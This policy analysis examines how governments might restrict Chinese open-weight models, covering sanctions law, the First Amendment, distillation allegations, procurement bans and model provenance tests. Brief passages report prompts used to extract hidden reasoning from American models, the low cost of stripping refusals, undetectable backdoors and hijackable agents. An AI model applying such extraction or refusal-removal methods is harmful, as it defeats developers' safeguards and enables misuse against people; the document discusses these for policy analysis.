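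Commerce's 2024 ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky suggests how a ban on Chinese open-weight models might work. Kaspersky had to stop selling its software to Americans and, later that year, stop sending them updates. Commerce didn't penalise people who kept using the copies they had, but antivirus software that can't recognise new viruses is soon useless, so most customers had good reason to leave. A copy of GLM-5.3, by contrast, will write exploits as well next year as it does today, so a similar ban would mainly affect future versions.

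The Commerce Department has considered using these rules on models. Axios reports that in the summer of 2025 the department circulated draft rules against Chinese open-source models within the administration, but that officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked them.

### Sanctions on a developer

Bigger threats are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Once the president declares an emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets him freeze foreign property and forbid Americans to deal with its owners. The Treasury Department usually does this by adding a company to a sanctions list. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese AI companies, according to Uren.

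Sanctions would hurt Moonshot far more than an Entity List entry would. American customers would have to stop paying for its service, and its talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about sharing revenue from K3 would have to end. Banks outside the United States would probably avoid it too, because they need access to dollars.

The effect on people who use the free weights is much less certain. They don't pay Moonshot, and many have never had contact with it. But Moonshot owns the copyright in the model and licenses it to them, so Treasury could argue that they are dealing in the company's property. They would have a strong counterargument based on the act itself.

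### The exemption for informational materials

Congress added an exemption to IEEPA, the Berman Amendment, in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. It bars the president from using the act to regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. The law's examples include publications, films, compact discs, artworks and news feeds. The 2019 order on foreign technology is also based on IEEPA, so the exemption limits Commerce's import rules as well as Treasury's sanctions.

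TikTok used the exemption in 2020, when the first Trump administration tried to ban the app. The government argued that it was only regulating business services, such as hosting. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the ban because it would at least indirectly stop Americans from exchanging videos, which are informational materials. The Biden administration later dropped the ban, so no appeals court ruled on the judges' reasoning.

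Someone defending the free use of Kimi K3 could argue that a weight file is information, because it is a long series of numbers that anyone can copy, study and publish, and Congress said that the format doesn't matter. The government could answer that a model performs tasks, whereas everything on Congress' list is for people to read, watch or hear. If any digital file counted as information, the president couldn't use IEEPA to keep out any foreign software, and the Kaspersky ban would have been unlawful.

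Treasury has also long read the exemption as covering only works that already exist when a transaction takes place. A published weight file already exists, but a chatbot's answer doesn't until someone asks the question. So the exemption may protect a free download better than it protects Moonshot's paid service, which is the part that sanctions could actually stop.

The Harvard Law Review essay notes that the customer who sued over the Anthropic order argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. No court seems to have decided whether model weights are informational materials. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a law that doesn't depend on IEEPA, as it did in 2024 when it ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app.

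### The First Amendment

A new law would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Moonshot couldn't invoke the amendment, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations acting abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Americans who download, study or publish the weights do have such rights, including a right to receive foreign material. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign "communist political propaganda" until the addressee asked for it in writing.

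In *Banning What Beats Us*, the commentator polispandit says the closest precedent is the encryption disputes of the 1990s, when the government treated encryption software as a munition. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program without a licence. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled 2–1 that his code was speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The ruling is a weak precedent because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before any rehearing. But another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code.

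Weights may deserve less protection than source code. Programmers read source code to understand each other's ideas, but nobody can read Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters that way. However, researchers learn from weights by examining and altering them, and can publish an altered model to show what they found.

The government's best precedent is probably *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). A magazine had published a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. Under that approach, a rule can restrict code if it serves a substantial public interest unrelated to expression and doesn't burden much more speech than necessary.

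The government's stated reason for a ban would therefore matter a great deal. The government could rely on *Corley* if it banned a model for its ability to build exploits, but banning one for repeating Communist Party narratives would restrict speech for its content, which courts almost never allow. Officials who want to act against Chinese AI often give both reasons at once.

The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law in January 2025, mainly because China could get data on 170 million American users through the app. That reasoning would help the government defend a ban on DeepSeek's app, but it doesn't apply to a copy of DeepSeek's model on a server in Ohio, because that copy sends no data to China.

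Courts are also willing to examine sanctions that affect speech. When President Trump sanctioned the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, American human rights advocates argued that the ban on providing him with "services" stopped them from giving him advice and evidence. The government called this an incidental burden on speech, and the ACLU (2025) replied that the order banned speech based on its content. A federal judge in Maine sided with the advocates in July 2025.

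These cases suggest that the government could probably forbid payments to Moonshot, and would have a reasonable chance of stopping cloud companies from serving a model with proven hacking ability. A ban on publishing or downloading the weights would be the hardest to defend in court and to enforce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC, in an article reposted on Slashdot, that a ban on open Chinese models could raise First Amendment issues and was "ultimately impossible" because the weights are freely available.

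JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, adds that nobody has explained how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. He recommends that the government prosecute fraud and trade-secret theft rather than restrict the code. CNAS's more hawkish *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) also opposes a ban on the models. It recommends that Washington "degrade" the developers, whom it accuses of smuggling chips and using rented ones abroad to avoid export controls.

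### Distillation as the ground for action

The administration's main complaint against these developers in 2026 has been distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies often do this legitimately to make small, cheap versions of their own models. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing ones, and they don't sell to China.

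In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused China of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, a week after Moonshot launched K3, he accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he also said legitimate distillation plays a "vital role" in open innovation. That distinction would let the government punish particular Chinese companies without attacking open models in general.

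The fullest statement of the case came on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun. According to Edwards (2026), in *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns*, the agencies allege that:

- the six companies have extracted abilities from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024;
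- they hid where their requests came from by sending them through cloud platforms and grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations";
- they used special prompts to get at reasoning that the American models normally hide;
- the Chinese government probably knew.

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also lists the American models each company targeted. CyberScoop quotes the advisory's strongest claim, that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of how these companies develop AI.

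There is good reason to doubt that last part. Uren reports that Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, said distillation couldn't explain away K3's performance. OpenAI is one of the companies that say they are being copied, so Ball had an incentive to say the opposite. Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, also thinks people overstate the effect of distillation and that it is becoming less important as training methods change.

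The timing also makes the accusation about Fable look doubtful. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, and the Commerce order kept it offline from 12 June to 1 July. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, so it had less than three weeks to collect answers from Fable 5, all of it late in K3's development. It might have used them in the final stages of training, and it might have used older Claude models for longer, but Fable can't have been the basis of K3.

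The volume of text is not decisive either. The companies extracted "billions of tokens", according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. Even 100 billion distilled tokens would be only 0.35 per cent of the 28.5 trillion on which Z.ai trained GLM-5. But developers teach models to reason and use tools late in training, with far less text, so a small amount of very good material could have a large effect.

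Some newer evidence supports the agencies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic introduced defences that it said cut the amount of reasoning an outsider could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. A month later, one of The Business Times' sources said that such defences had partly caused the delay to GLM-5.5. If so, distillation was saving Z.ai a good deal of time. Yet the company still released GLM-5.4 that month. Most likely, distillation makes Chinese models cheaper and quicker to build, and the labs could produce slightly worse ones without it.

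Regulators could use the dispute over distillation as a reason to punish a developer without proving that its models are dangerous. But the dispute has little to do with safety, because K3 would be just as likely to attempt a cyberattack if Moonshot stopped distilling.

### Imposed and threatened measures

| Measure | Whom it binds | Effect on downloads | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
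| Entity List entry for Z.ai | Anyone sending it American technology | None | In force since January 2025 |
| Entity List entry for DeepSeek | Anyone sending it American technology | None | Approved internally, not imposed |
| Rule on overseas data centres | Chip suppliers and data centres | None now; may delay new models | In force since 19 November |
| Ban under the foreign-technology rules | American hosts and users | Could remove files from American sites | Drafted in 2025 and shelved |
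| Sanctions under IEEPA | Americans who deal with the developer | Uncertain, because of the exemption | Threatened in July |
| Distillation advisory | Nobody | None | Published in September |

By mid-October, Commerce had listed no companies for distillation, according to Zhou, and it doesn't seem to have listed any since. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft by Representative Bill Huizenga that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian companies that copy American models and consider Entity List entries and IEEPA sanctions. In June, Huizenga offered a version, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (Huizenga, 2026), as an amendment to a larger bill.

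The administration has held back partly because American companies disagree. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a *New York Times* account in which OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against the restrictions. Both sides have commercial interests, since OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the Chinese developers and Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. Start-ups also opposed restrictions, and in July the investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies wrote that losing access to these models would be a "tax on intelligence", according to the Atlantic Council article.

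The White House's framework for testing advanced AI is voluntary, covers closed models before release and explicitly leaves open models alone after release, so it doesn't fill the gap. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen".

### State and federal frontier-safety laws

California and New York have passed safety laws for the developers of the most capable models. Neither law exempts foreign companies, but their thresholds leave out almost every Chinese developer.

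California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Any developer of such a model must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only these larger developers face fines, of up to $1 million per violation.

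| Model | Estimated training compute | Share of California's threshold | Developer's annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3% | Not published |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3% | Not published |
| Qwen3-235B | 4.8 × 10^24 | 5% | About $137 billion (Alibaba) |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 × 10^24 | 7% | $105 million |

Kimi K3 is much bigger than any of these. Its training took about 3.7 × 10^25 operations if Moonshot trained it on 40 trillion tokens and it uses the same share of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V3 does. That would put K3 well over the European threshold but at little more than a third of the Californian one. SB 53 also counts later rounds of training, but these would have to use 1.7 times as much compute as the first for K3 to reach California's threshold.

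Alibaba easily has enough revenue to count as a large developer under SB 53, but its published figures for Qwen3 put training compute far below the law's threshold. Z.ai falls short on both revenue and compute. The law also applies only to whoever trained the model, not to an American host or user, so a cloud company could serve a Chinese model above the compute threshold without having to publish anything under SB 53.

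New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have been more of a problem for Chinese labs, because it also covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. If the September advisory is right, that could have included several Chinese models far below 10^26 operations. But Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier-safety bill in May 2026, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser.

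The federal proposals are more ambitious, but none is law. *Bipartisan Bill Seeks ‘Kill Switch’ for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, by Yona, describes a July 2026 House bill that would require some frontier developers to maintain a way to shut down their models. Anthropic showed in June that it can shut down a hosted model. Moonshot could also shut down its own service, but not downloaded copies of its models.

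Three broader proposals were before Congress in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause to others. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is milder and would set no binding federal safety standards.

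China wouldn't let American evaluators into a lab in Hangzhou, and a cyberattack victim who won damages against Z.ai would have as much trouble collecting them as a European regulator would have collecting a fine. Requiring approval before release could do more, but only if the rule also stopped American hosts from offering unapproved models. Much would depend on how lawmakers define an advanced model. If they copy California's threshold of 10^26 operations, they will probably miss every Chinese model whose training figures are public. A definition based on what a model can do would be more likely to cover GLM-5.3, which came close to the best American models at writing exploits.

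## Rules for the companies and agencies that use the models

Western governments can tell their own agencies what to buy and their own companies what to run or disclose, even though they can't make Moonshot or DeepSeek obey them. They can enforce these rules on companies that have offices and bank accounts in their jurisdiction and often hold government contracts. The rules don't change the model itself, and they work only if a company knows which model it is using.

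### DeepSeek on government systems

The strictest American rule in force is section 1532 of the annual defence act. The act became law on 18 December 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Section 1532 gave the Secretary of Defense until 17 January 2026 to order DeepSeek's AI off all Pentagon systems and devices.

The AGORA database entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the text of the ban. It covers any AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High Flyer. It also covers AI from companies that High Flyer funds or supports, or in which it owns at least 20 per cent. Because the ban applies to AI and not just to an app, it covers a downloaded copy of R1 as well as DeepSeek's chatbot.

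For other developers based in China, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, the secretary only has to "consider" guidance removing models that pose a risk to national security. The act therefore doesn't require the Pentagon to remove Z.ai's GLM-5.3, even though Z.ai is on the Entity List and testers have found GLM-5.3 to be the Chinese model most capable of hacking. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have announced any such guidance.

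Contractors may not use DeepSeek's AI in their work on a Pentagon contract. Freshfields, a law firm, compares this with section 889 of the 2019 defence act, which banned equipment from Huawei and other Chinese companies. Section 889 also stopped the government from hiring companies that used the equipment in unrelated parts of their business, whereas a defence contractor can still use DeepSeek for unrelated work, such as answering commercial customers' questions.

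The secretary can grant waivers for research, security testing, intelligence and military operations, and essential functions, but must take steps to limit the risk. Without the waiver for testing, the Pentagon would have trouble studying models that its opponents use. A separate provision bans DeepSeek from the intelligence agencies' systems. It gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write the first standards, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*.

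Many other governments restricted DeepSeek earlier. Texas, New York and Virginia banned it from state devices in January and February 2025, and the US Navy told its staff not to use it. Taiwan barred government agencies from using DeepSeek, several South Korean ministries blocked it on work computers, and Australia ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services. The Czech government followed in July.

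Most of these bans responded to DeepSeek storing data in China, so they mainly target its app and online service. The Czech ban is based on the national cybersecurity agency's warning, which exempts open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers. A Czech ministry could therefore run R1 on its own computers, but the Pentagon would need a waiver to do the same.

None of these governments seems to have published figures on compliance. An IT department can easily check whether an app is on a phone it manages, but it may not know which model is inside a product it buys. In September 2026, Reuters reported that an American government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. The defence act didn't prevent this, because its mandatory ban covers neither Alibaba nor civilian agencies.

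### Proposals for wider restrictions

The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the restrictions to every federal agency and to other Chinese developers. Representatives John Moolenaar, a Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat, introduced it in June 2025, and Senators Rick Scott and Gary Peters introduced a Senate version. A government council would list AI from foreign adversaries, and agencies could use anything on the list only for limited purposes, such as research and testing. Neither chamber seems to have passed the bill.

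Two House committees, one of them chaired by Moolenaar, reported on Chinese models in November 2026. Among their 12 recommendations is a ban on Chinese models in federal agencies' systems and in the work contractors do for the government, with waivers only in limited cases. They would also ban the models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The infrastructure ban would affect private power and water companies that sell nothing to the government. The committees also recommend a standard for recording where models come from and government support for American open models. The recommendations come from two Republican chairmen and have no legal force.

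The Trump administration considered another approach, an executive order requiring American companies that host Chinese models to guarantee their security and accept liability if someone compromised them. Officials who feared the order would harm innovation stopped it, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), summarising Axios reporting. By July 2026 several of those officials had left, and the administration favoured a "slower and more durable" approach based on procurement rules, threats of Entity List designations and public warnings.

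Warnings are the easiest of these to issue. The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office had considered warning businesses about the risks of Chinese models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would publicise those risks and promote American open models. A warning doesn't oblige anyone to stop using a model, but a cautious company may treat it as a sign of stricter rules to come.

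Reuters reported in November that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to ChinaTechNews, which carried the story as *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the aim was to discourage the use of these models while avoiding restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Moolenaar welcomed the idea, but it wasn't clear whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

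A disclosure rule would fill a gap in what the government knows. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so an official looking at payments would have missed both. But a notice that names only Alibaba could mislead an Airbnb guest into thinking that Alibaba receives their messages. The notice would be more useful if it also named the company hosting the model and explained what data the model can access.

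The rule would also need a minimum level of use. Without one, a company might have to disclose a model that a single engineer tried briefly. DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Its engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers.

### From Kimi to Cursor

Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A Moonshot model can pass through several American companies before it reaches a finished product, and a government could regulate each of those companies.

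Regulators could order Hugging Face, which hosts Kimi's weights, to remove them or label them as Chinese. Labels are hard to keep accurate because the site has more than 2 million models and uploaders write the descriptions. Someone could upload a modified Kimi and claim to have trained it from scratch. Hugging Face could reduce this problem by checking new uploads against known models.

A company that doesn't want to run the weights itself can use a host. Airbnb does this with its customised Qwen models, one of which summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The government could require the host to test the model, keep records, filter requests or stop serving it. The host would probably comply, since refusing would put far more than one customer's business at risk.

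Requiring hosts to guarantee a model's security is less sensible. Nobody can certify that a large model has no backdoor, so a careful host might drop Chinese models altogether. Airbnb could then run Qwen on its own servers, with no host liable and no outside company monitoring it. Requiring hosts to run specified tests and fix known faults would be less likely to drive customers away from them.

Anysphere then gave its modified Kimi a new name, the step at which a buyer can most easily lose track of the model's origin. The US government could require Anysphere to name the base model and keep a record of what it changed. SpaceX now owns Anysphere, so the government has a large American company to hold responsible.

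The House committees propose an "AI bill of materials". *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cisco and the AI company VAIL, suggests that such a document could list the base model, the main datasets, any models that generated training data, the licences, and everyone who can still access or update the finished model. A bank buying Cursor could then see that Composer 2 came from Kimi and check whether Moonshot still had any access.

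Some of Cursor's customers may have their own obligations. Suppose a defence contractor uses Composer 2 to write software for the Pentagon. The defence act doesn't seem to forbid this, because Moonshot isn't DeepSeek. Even if the Pentagon issued guidance against Moonshot's models, the contractor could argue that an American company developed Composer 2. The act bans AI "developed by" certain companies but doesn't specify how much an American company must change a model to count as its developer.

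The same problem already affects DeepSeek. Nvidia made AceReason-Nemotron-7B by further training a DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek had built on Qwen. The Pentagon could reasonably treat the Nvidia model as DeepSeek's AI, as American AI or as both. If Congress wants to cover derivatives, it should say so and decide how far back to trace them.

DoorDash also uses Kimi for some tasks in an internal system. A government could order the company to keep an inventory of its models and replace any prohibited ones. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. A ban would therefore need a transition period for some uses but not all.

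### How well provenance tests work

If Anysphere refused to name its base model, a regulator could try to identify it by testing. This is fairly reliable with access to the weights. Cisco has published a free tool that compares two models' designs and, if that is inconclusive, their weights. A fine-tuned model keeps much of its base model's pattern of weights, while corresponding weights in two separately trained models are almost uncorrelated, even if the models have the same design.

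Cisco tested the tool on 111 pairs of models, about half related, and it got four wrong. It correctly identified every ordinary derivative, including those that another organisation had released under a new name. The errors involved drastic changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to four layers or rebuilding its vocabulary. Cisco chose the pairs and tested its own product, so an independent test might find more mistakes. But a company that has only fine-tuned Kimi would struggle to hide the model's origin from someone with both sets of weights.

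A regulator would usually need a legal order to get the weights of a closed product such as Composer 2. Without them, it can only query the product and compare the answers with those of a suspected base model. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) describes the best such method among those it compares.

Their method works a little like catching a student who has copied someone else's mistakes. Two good models will often agree on correct answers, so the test uses multiple-choice questions that the base model gets wrong. The researchers select 40 wrong answers that the base model gives consistently and confidently, and that an unrelated model rarely gives. They then put the questions to the suspect model, rotating the answer options so that a preference for option A, for example, doesn't distort the result. The score is the share of answers that match:

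*A* = matching answers / (number of questions × number of option orders)

In one example, a derivative of Qwen2.5-7B matched its parent on 39 of 40 questions. Another Qwen model, which Alibaba had trained separately, matched Qwen2.5-7B on 10. The researchers tested 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related. With the threshold set to wrongly identify 1 per cent of unrelated pairs as related, the method detected 87.8 per cent of the related pairs. Four older methods detected between 7 and 19 per cent.

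One of those older methods came from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), which reports that the method detected 80 to 90 per cent of derivatives in the paper's own tests. Zhang and colleagues detected 19 per cent with it, partly because they often used different prompt formats for the base model and the suspect. A regulator testing a commercial product can't control the hidden instructions the company adds to each request, so its results may not match the best laboratory results.

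In a large search, even a 1 per cent false-positive rate could lead a regulator to accuse companies wrongly. Suppose it tests 1,000 products, of which 20 are based on Kimi. At the rates that Zhang and colleagues report, it would correctly identify about 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 10 of the others. If it compared 20 Chinese models with a product that used none of them, the chance of at least one false match would be about 18 per cent, assuming independent errors.

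Zhang and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi, and assumed that nobody was trying to evade detection. Their questions came from a public collection, so a company could retrain its model to answer them differently. They warn against basing an enforcement decision on the score alone.

Tests may also identify the right developer but the wrong model. *TokenPrint* (2026) examines four models that DeepSeek made by further training Qwen. Its method ranked the documented base model first in only one case. In the other three, the top match was a close relative, either another Qwen model or another of DeepSeek's Qwen-based models. That might be enough to enforce a ban on all Chinese models, but not to tell a company whether its product inherited a flaw from a particular release.

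Provenance tests are therefore best for checking what companies disclose. If Anysphere said it had trained Composer 2 from scratch but a test found a close match with Kimi, a regulator would have good reason to demand the weights and training records. The regulator could then run the more reliable comparison before imposing a penalty.

### Objections from industry

On 24 July 2026, a week after Kimi K3 became available, American technology companies published an open letter defending open-weight models. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it in the first post on his new X account. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories include DoorDash, SpaceX and OpenAI, which had reportedly pressed for restrictions on its Chinese rivals.

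The signatories accept that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose banning open weights, because open models lower costs, give customers control over their data and help defenders prepare for attackers who use AI. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates security risks too.

These are strong arguments against banning open models in general, but they don't settle what to do about Chinese ones. The letter never mentions China. A company could sign it and still think the Pentagon should avoid DeepSeek, or that Anysphere should tell customers what Composer 2 is based on. Disclosure would also help with the tracing problem the signatories acknowledge.

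The cost of a broad ban is a better objection to it. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that American start-ups would bear most of the cost of restrictions, because they have built products on models they can control. An association of 200 small companies has also urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open models. The House committees' findings partly support this argument. According to Bot Mutiny, the committees found that the best American open model ranked tenth in a recent independent comparison, behind six Chinese ones.

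The burden depends on who has to switch and how quickly. Most of DoorDash's Chinese models would be technically easy to replace, though the replacements might cost more to run. A small start-up whose only product is built around a modified Qwen could be in much more trouble. A ban limited to government work would spare most start-ups. A disclosure rule would let them keep the model, but they might lose some customers.

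Critics also suspect that security is an excuse for protecting American companies. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, wrote in July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition." In Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese experts called the congressional investigation politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

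The suspicion is reasonable, since the committees openly want to build an American alternative, but a government can have both commercial and security motives. A restriction looks more like protectionism when it covers uses where a model's Chinese origin makes little difference. It is easy to justify keeping DeepSeek's online service away from military secrets on security grounds, but much harder to justify stopping Airbnb from summarising support calls with a model on an American server.

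The committees also point to Chinese military purchasing. They found a July tender for an army cyber training facility that required DeepSeek, and another military project that called for models from four Chinese developers on a network with no internet connection. Large American companies use some of the same model families. The military purchases are a good reason to worry about what Chinese soldiers can do with the models, but they are little evidence that Airbnb's copy is unsafe. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have also built on Meta's Llama.

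Finally, criminals ignore procurement rules, including any requirement to file an AI bill of materials. The House committees put the cost of stripping the refusals from Z.ai's newest open model at $4,400, and someone who did so could use the model to attack a hospital.

This objection is right about misuse, but procurement rules protect an agency from leaking its own data, buying an agent that outsiders can hijack, or depending on a supplier that might cut it off. Rules for hosts could also stop some criminals from using American servers. But supporters shouldn't present these rules as a defence against a criminal with a private copy of a model.

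### Rules based on origin or on tests

A government could require every model to pass the same security tests before an agency or power company used it, instead of banning Chinese models. A ban would block a Chinese model that passes those tests and allow an American one that fails them.

| Case | Ban on Chinese models | Same security tests for every model |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 reads email on an agency's own server | Forbidden | Allowed if it resists hijacking well enough |
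| Attackers can easily hijack an American model | Allowed | Rejected |
| Nvidia builds a model on Qwen | Depends on how the law treats derivatives | Judged on its results |
| An agency sends files to DeepSeek's own service | Forbidden | Rejected only if the rules also cover where data goes |
| A Chinese developer has hidden a backdoor in the weights | Keeps the model out if the agency knows its origin | Testers may miss it |

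A ban is simpler and takes fewer resources when the developer's identity is obvious. An agency doesn't have to prove that a model is dangerous, which matters when the danger is a backdoor that nobody can reliably find. The ban also prevents dependence on a supplier that Beijing might control. But it treats every Chinese model alike, even though government testers have found large differences between them. An agency could replace GLM-5.2 with an American model that is easier to hijack.

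Nvidia's Nemotron models show how hard it can be to decide which models count as Chinese. American companies and officials often treat Nemotron as a domestic alternative to Chinese models. Chang and colleagues examined 46 Nemotron models and found that Nvidia had built 27 on Qwen weights, ten on its own weights, and nine on Meta's Llama.

The researchers then measured each model's behaviour and found its 100 closest matches in a catalogue of 1,159 models. Qwen models made up 28.1 per cent of the matches for the Qwen-based group, 20.4 per cent for the group based on Nvidia's own weights and 3.9 per cent for the Llama-based group, compared with 14.9 per cent of the whole catalogue. So even models with Nvidia's own weights behaved somewhat more like Qwen than expected, perhaps because Nvidia has used Qwen to generate training data. When the researchers compared the weights, they didn't find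 the same resemblance in that group.

A law could ban Qwen's weights but allow models trained on Qwen's answers, or it could ban both. Banning both would be much harder to enforce and might exclude many American models. Neither using Qwen's weights nor training on its answers necessarily makes a model unsafe.

Testing every model avoids these questions, and a European government could apply the same rule to American suppliers. But someone has to pay for the tests and repeat them for each important new version. Agencies could share results from a body such as CAISI to avoid each examining the same model. They would still need to test their own products, because the damage a hijacked model can do depends on what its operator lets it access.

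The best rules would consider a model's country of origin only where it affects the risk. For a hosted service, the government should ask who runs it, who can read the data and which country's courts can give the operator orders. It could exclude Chinese weights from intelligence and weapons systems, where even a small chance of a backdoor may be unacceptable. For most other uses, it could require disclosure of the base model and the same security tests for everyone. Airbnb could then keep using Qwen to summarise support calls, while a pipeline company would need much stronger evidence before letting any model, Chinese or American, operate its valves.

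## Chinese law and agreements with Beijing

Beijing, unlike any Western regulator, can order Moonshot or Z.ai not to publish a model while the company still has the only copy. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that Chinese officials didn't see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped it. This inference assumes that officials examined each model before its release, which Chinese law doesn't clearly require.

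### What public AI services must do

China's main rule on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, covers companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

A technical standard from February 2024, since made a national standard, gives an idea of what the assessment involves. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from subversion and discrimination to copyright infringement. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. The limit on refusing harmless questions stops a company from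 passing with a model that refuses everything.

These tests measure the service that ordinary Chinese users get, so they don't show what the model will do after someone has trained away its refusals. Under the standard, companies should watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for any of these.

The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the mainland public, so a company that uploads weights to Hugging Face for foreign users seems to fall outside them. But the big developers also run chatbots in China, and those must meet the Measures' requirements. The weights they release abroad keep much of the resulting political training, presumably because developers don't want to train a separate model for export. Chinese law therefore affects how a downloaded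 model talks about Taiwan, but has little effect on whether it will write an exploit.

### Catastrophic risk in Chinese policy

Chinese policy documents do discuss such dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee and China's cyber emergency centre published in September 2025, covers loss of control over AI and the use of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns that flaws in an open model can spread to everything people build on it, and that criminals can adapt such a model for crime. But the framework is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

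A binding amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It commits the state to improving AI ethics rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. It does not specifically require developers to test a model before publishing its weights, and no other Chinese law in force seems to require this either.

Some Chinese scholars want legal limits on the release of open-weight models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a May 2026 discussion at the Supreme People's Court, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic open-source technology would only have to register it. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not publish anything that affected national security. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to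 bar the release of any weights that could help make the components of a biological or chemical weapon, or find vulnerabilities in computer systems.

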